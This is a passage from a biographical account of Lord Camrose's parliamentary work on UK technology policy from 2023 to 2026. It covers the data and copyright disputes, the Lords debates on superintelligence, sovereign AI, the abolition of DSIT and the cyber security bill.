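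Stowell, Bassam and Clement-Jones asked whether the government's late Commons amendments had weakened the bill. Closing the debate, Camrose said that was "absolutely not the intention" (Parallel Parliament, *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Bill Debate*, 2023). One amendment gave firms a full appeal on the merits against fines, so they could argue that a penalty was too high or unnecessary. They could challenge most of the regulator's other decisions only by judicial review, in which a court decides whether the regulator acted lawfully. Camrose pointed out that the change matched existing competition law, but it still benefited the firms. The bill became law on 24 May 2024, the last day of the session.

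Camrose had a larger part in the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill. He moved its second reading on 19 December 2023 and presented it as a way to build trust in how organisations use data. The government wanted to simplify the rules the UK had inherited from the EU. Church Times (2024) reported that the Bishop of St Albans, Alan Smith, argued that the bill did not do enough to safeguard human rights. It also reported concerns about how the police and security services would account for their access to personal information. Camrose acknowledged that the bill was complex but said that people would keep control of their data.

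The Lords finished examining the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill line by line on 24 April 2024, but it still had stages to go when Sunak called the election. In the last days of a session, the parties agree which unfinished bills to save. They did not save this one, and it fell without a final vote after Camrose had worked on it for five months. *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill falls* (2024), by the technology industry's trade association techUK, blames a failure in the Lords to agree on late amendments about data sharing with the Department for Work and Pensions.

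### The copyright code

Companies train AI models on large collections of text, images and music, much of it under copyright. In March 2023 the government promised a code of practice by the summer to settle how copyright applied to such training, according to Osborne Clarke's *UK AI and copyright voluntary code of practice dropped* (2024). The Intellectual Property Office, which was in Camrose's brief, brought AI companies and the creative industries together to write it.

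In the July 2023 debate, Camrose said that copying a work to extract data from it infringed copyright unless the owner had licensed it or a legal exception applied. The parties disagreed about how far the exceptions went, and the courts had yet to decide. In November he told the committee that he did not believe infringement was necessary for successful AI. But he declined Stowell's request for a formal statement of the government's view of the law, because the answer might differ from one model to another.

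Baroness Harding of Winscombe asked Camrose why AI needed a voluntary agreement when every other kind of copyright infringement needed a law. He replied that AI could copy far more, far faster, and that a company could easily train its model in another country. Training abroad is a real difficulty for any national law, but the scale and speed of copying are, if anything, reasons for a stronger one.

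He still hoped that a "landing zone" existed, although the law firm Pinsent Masons said the working group had last met as a whole on 12 October. On 6 February 2024 the government gave up on the code, saying in its response to the white paper consultation that the group would not be able to agree an effective one. In May Stowell wrote to Donelan that the government's work on copyright was "inadequate and deteriorating", and that its reluctance to act amounted to endorsing what the technology companies were doing.

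When members questioned him on 9 May, Camrose said the government was "far from content" with the situation, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI* (2024). He predicted that the solution would combine technology, international standards and some changes to copyright law, although in November he had very much hoped to avoid legislation. The question was still unsettled when he left office on 5 July, and he faced it again from the opposition front bench in 2025.

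## Opposition spokesman on technology since 2024

After the election of July 2024, Sunak, now leader of the opposition, made Camrose shadow minister for science, innovation and technology. Kemi Badenoch kept him in the post when she became party leader that November. The post covered most of the subjects he had handled as a minister.

A shadow minister in the Lords can question ministers, reply to their statements, propose amendments to their bills and advise his party's members how to vote. He has no department and cannot change policy himself. No party has a majority in the Lords, so he needs help from Liberal Democrats or crossbenchers to win a vote, and the Commons can still reverse the result.

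In this role he speaks mostly for his party. According to a Parallel Parliament count from June 2025 or later, he had voted 73 times since the election and never against the majority of Conservatives. His voting record therefore doesn't show where his own opinions might differ from the party's.

It is unclear when the post ended. UK Parliament dates it from 1 September 2024 to 29 April 2026, when he lost his seat, and lists nothing later. Other biographies give the end date as 22 July 2026. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, who had often answered him for the government, left DSIT that day, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Baroness Lloyd of Effra*. He continued to act as a spokesman after both dates. Westminster Brief, a website that archives debates, records him welcoming a social media ban for under-16s on behalf of "these Benches" on 16 June, and speaking on the cyber security bill as late as 7 September.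 His title since DSIT closed is unclear.

### The data bill and the copyright dispute

Labour brought back much of the data bill that Camrose had lost when Sunak called the election in its new Data (Use and Access) Bill. As opposition spokesman, Camrose was now responsible for challenging the legislation.

One clause dealt with decisions that computers make about people, such as refusing a loan. On 21 January 2025 Camrose moved an amendment to apply the white paper's five principles to any automated decision involving AI. The Lords rejected it by 112 votes to 79, according to UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025). Both tellers (vote counters) for the losing side were Conservatives, which suggests that the party had organised the vote.

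As a minister, Camrose had been slow to accept that these principles needed the force of law, but in opposition he proposed a legal duty himself. The drafting was weak because it required "the AI programme" to have due regard for the principles, and software cannot owe a legal duty. A customer refused a loan would still have needed to know whether the bank or the software's developer was responsible.

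The larger dispute was over copyright. The crossbencher Baroness Kidron, a film director, wanted AI companies to disclose which copyrighted works they used to train their models. Without this disclosure, a novelist who suspects that a company trained its chatbot on her books will struggle to demand payment or win in court. Ministers answered that they wanted to settle copyright as a whole after a consultation, and offered Parliament a report on the subject in the meantime.

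A bill goes back and forth between the two chambers until they agree on the text. Conservative votes helped Kidron pass her amendments in the Lords, but the government used its Commons majority to remove them. The Lords debated the bill on 12 and 19 May and on 2, 4 and 11 June.

Camrose's own amendment seems to have been more modest than Kidron's. A speech of 12 May that Westminster Brief lists under his name supported an amendment to improve the government's promised report. A better report would have given Parliament more information about the problem, but only Kidron's amendment would have given the novelist an answer. A speech of 19 May, also listed under his name, praised Kidron's "tenacity and determination". The archive sometimes prints other members' words under his name, so both attributions are only probable.

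The bill became law that June without the disclosure duty. In one of the last debates, Lord Clement-Jones, the Liberal Democrat spokesman, said he shared Kidron's "profound anger and frustration" (Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*).

Labour, like Camrose before it, failed to find a settlement. In July 2026 a member asked why the government had still not committed to a legal duty of transparency. The minister replied that the government had acknowledged in March that neither the creative industries nor the technology companies supported its earlier proposals. It would do further work "over the summer and beyond", according to Westminster Brief.

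### Superintelligent AI

Lord Fairfax, who had warned Camrose about superintelligence in 2023, opened another debate on the subject on 8 January 2026. The head of MI5, the domestic security service, had recently spoken of future AI systems that might escape human control. Fairfax asked the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and seek an international ban (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

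Camrose recalled that on his first university course in AI, in 1999, artificial general intelligence (AGI) had been closer to a thought experiment than a serious possibility. He then set out what the Conservatives considered the three requirements for keeping frontier AI safe and controllable. He did not take up Fairfax's call for a ban.

The first requirement was an internationally accepted definition of AGI, without which he thought regulation would always lag behind the technology. This is doubtful, because a government could regulate models by what they can do in tests or how much computing power was used to train them, and leave the definition to researchers.

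He also wanted international coordination, because the hardware, data, energy and skills behind any significant AI system are spread around the world. He said several international bodies were working on safety standards, but with too little coordination or impact to be reassuring.

The last requirement was to keep AI aligned with human goals as both change. Camrose said that nobody knew what this meant in practice, or how to turn it into rules and enforce them. In 2023 he had told Fraser that this problem could be solved, but he now stressed how little anyone knew about solving it, which was closer to what Fairfax had said throughout.

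He ended by quoting, "somewhat unwillingly", Vladimir Putin's claim that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Some countries and organisations therefore have more reason to move fast than to move safely. Camrose hoped Britain would show leadership, but did not explain how that would change others' incentives.

Lord Leong, replying for the government, said that the AI Security Institute, Labour's new name for the AI Safety Institute, had tested more than 30 frontier models and was leading an international network on testing methods. It would also distribute up to £15 million for research on keeping AI controllable. He hoped the government's international work would reassure Camrose, but did not take up the request for a shared definition. Leong, who had promised urgent binding regulation before the election, now said he personally thought it would be "very difficult" for one bill to cover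 everything.

Camrose returned to the subject on 26 January, when Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, asked about plans to regulate the development of superintelligent AI. Camrose said any such regulation would have to be global because companies can do AI research almost anywhere. He asked whether Britain was making full use of its "considerable convening power", and whether that weekend's political uncertainty might weaken it. Lloyd called his first point extremely important. She cited Britain's relations with the EU, the United States, India and France, and its role in coordinating the testing network, but did not address the political uncertainty (Parallel Parliament (2026)).

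Three days later another Conservative, Lord Markham, responded for the party to a proposal for an international moratorium. He took the risks seriously but opposed a "one-sided moratorium", because he was more worried about North Korea or al-Qaeda building superintelligence first. He argued that superintelligence needed far fewer resources than a nuclear weapon and would be easier to hide (Parallel Parliament (2026)).

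Lord Goldsmith of Richmond Park, also a Conservative, had pointed out on 8 January that the most advanced systems depend on scarce chipmaking machines and enormous data centres. If he is right, a few countries could together control much of the development of these systems without worldwide agreement. Camrose's point about the supply chain supports this, since a country that needs others to help build a frontier system would find it hard to build one in secret.

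### Sovereign AI and recruitment

In June 2026 Britain was reminded of its dependence on American technology. On 16 June Kidron told the Lords that President Trump had given the AI company Anthropic less than 90 minutes to cut off non-US citizens from its models Mythos and Fable. The minister confirmed that both models were then unavailable worldwide, including in the United States. Westminster Brief reports the exchange.

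Lord Tarassenko, a crossbencher and adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, proposed that the institute lead a team to train a British model for "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars". Camrose welcomed this, but asked what the government meant by "sovereign AI". It could mean that Britain owned all the hardware, software and data, or only that it had an AI capability of its own. He said it would be very difficult to see the way forward without a definition.

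The distinction affects how the government spends its money. Owning everything would mean making advanced chips in Britain, which would be very expensive. A British model running on American chips would cost much less and protect users if a company withdrew its model, but not if chip exports were banned.

The minister replied that sovereignty was "not just about controlling AI models" but also about having leverage over key parts of the supply chain, through technologies that other countries could not do without. She named five priorities, from efficient computing to AI for health, and had already described £1.6 billion of investment, most of it for hardware. Lloyd had described a broader scope the previous November, when she said that the government's Sovereign AI Unit covered the "full AI stack", though it would concentrate on areas where Britain had the best opportunities (Parallel Parliament's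 *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025)). Leverage may deter another government from cutting Britain off, but it takes time to use, so it might not help a hospital that has lost its software and needs a replacement the same day.

In June 2025, after reports that Microsoft had withdrawn services from the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, Camrose had already asked how the government would stop foreign companies from unexpectedly withdrawing software from public bodies. According to Parallel Parliament, Baroness Jones of Whitchurch answered that Microsoft strongly denied the reports and that the government kept its commercial relationships under review.

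In April 2026 he also raised the official guidance on using AI responsibly in recruitment, and the minister replied that it already set out good practice for employers and agencies buying such systems. In July he welcomed the government's spending on AI skills but doubted that it knew which skills employers wanted, because the misuse of technology had so badly damaged the recruitment market (Westminster Brief). His worry is sensible, because if applicants use AI to send out hundreds of applications and employers use it to reject them, neither the applications nor the rejections are good evidence of who can do the job.

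### Regulators and the end of DSIT

Since leaving office, Camrose has said that the framework he defended as a minister is "standing the test of time". Labour ministers still say, as the framework did, that existing regulators should deal with most AI in their own sectors, and Leong gave the previous government credit for the institute. But the framework also lasted because Labour had not introduced the binding rules it promised in its manifesto. Camrose's government had concluded by 2024 that the framework needed some legal force, and he had tried to give it that force in the data bill.

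On 16 July 2026 he said he understood the policy of giving regulators most of the work on AI, but that the cyber security bill would bring an "extremely significant expansion" of their powers and workload. He asked whether the government planned any more additions, whether the regulators would have the skills and money, and whether the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, supported the approach. The minister said regulators would be able to recover more of their costs through fees, after consultation, and would get technical advice from the National Cyber Security Centre. She did not say whether more duties were planned or whether Burnham supported the approach (Westminster Brief).

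Camrose had faced much the same question as a minister, and he was now pressing Labour on the main weakness of a system he had helped to run.

Burnham abolished DSIT within days. In the Lords on 21 July, Baroness Anderson of Stoke-on-Trent, a Cabinet Office minister, answered an urgent question from Clement-Jones about the abolition (Lords Whips' *Oral Questions* (2026)). Camrose accepted that a minister for AI at the Cabinet table gave the subject "timely prominence", but said that the change removed a good deal of clarity. He asked whether the new business department, the Cabinet Office or the AI minister was responsible for AI policy.

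Anderson told the House that the AI Security Institute would join the office serving the prime minister and Cabinet, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*. The Sovereign AI Unit and the main research funding body would move to the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, and the Government Digital Service would move to the culture department. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, would attend Cabinet and work from the Cabinet Office, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed*.

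Anderson defended the change, saying science and technology should not be "an isolated issue" in one department. Ben Johnson, a former DSIT adviser, replied in City AM's *‘Phenomenal waste of time’: Burnham slammed over plans to dismantle tech department* that AI would now have to compete for attention with steel and workers' rights. Camrose's question was narrower and harder to answer, because a list of where each body sits does not show who would decide if the institute found a model dangerous while the Sovereign AI Unit wanted to back the company that makes it.

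### The cyber security bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill extends 2018 rules that require operators of essential services to protect their computer systems. It adds large data centres, companies that manage the electricity flowing to and from smart appliances, and firms that run other organisations' IT, as the minister explained to the Lords (Westminster Brief).

Camrose had been asking about the bill since April 2025, when he asked how much extra work it would create for cyber security professionals. At its second reading in July 2026, he was among several members who raised reform of the Computer Misuse Act, according to CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform in CSR Bill*. The Act criminalises unauthorised access to computers, and the campaign argues that it holds back researchers who look for weaknesses to fix them.

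UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* sets out five new clauses that he and Markham proposed for the committee stage in September.

| Subject | What the government would have to do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of the rules | Assess whether to include other organisations whose failure would seriously harm the economy or daily life | 12 months after the Act |
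| Company reporting | Issue guidance making larger regulated businesses report each year on their cyber security plans | 6 months after the Act |
| Hostile states | Keep a register of foreign powers that threaten critical systems | 6 months after the Act |
| Risk from those states | Review the risk from each one and report to Parliament | 6 months after the register |
| Personal data | Consult on whether public bodies would be more resilient if they collected less data and anonymised more | 1 month after the Act |

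The first two proposals partly conflict with his concern about workload. A review of the scope could give the same regulators more companies to supervise, and annual reports would take up the time of the security staff he had asked about in 2025. However, the reporting duty would apply only to larger businesses that the rules already covered.

The register would have been the boldest change. If GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, confirmed that a state had used its agencies or affiliates to attack essential services in the previous seven years, that state had to be included. Both Houses would have had to approve the register. The government could keep the later report on each state secret on national security grounds, but the clause on the register had no such exception. Ministers, who sometimes prefer not to accuse another government in public, would have had less freedom to stay silent.

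The bill was in Grand Committee, where members cannot vote and mostly use amendments to get an explanation from the minister. On 7 September, the last day, Camrose said he was surprised at the speed of progress on such an important bill. On 19 October, the government proposed its own amendment to help it understand how cyber incidents involving AI happen and prevent them from recurring (Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). By 24 November, the bill was back in the Commons, which was considering the Lords' changes, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

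### Outside roles

Opposition spokesmen may take outside work that ministers have to give up. Besides the consultancy for which he sought ACOBA's advice, Camrose registered two roles with technology companies, according to Consolidate's copy of the register. The entry for 17 December 2024 lists him as a non-executive director of Lumi, an "educational and recruitment technology provider". The entry for 25 March 2025 lists him as an adviser to Conquer Technologies Ltd, a software engineering consultancy. The Conquer role is listed under earnings but with no amount, and neither entry describes the work.

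In 2026 he asked questions about recruitment and skills, subjects that overlap with Lumi's business. Members of the Lords may speak on subjects in which they have an interest if they register it and declare it when it is relevant to the debate.
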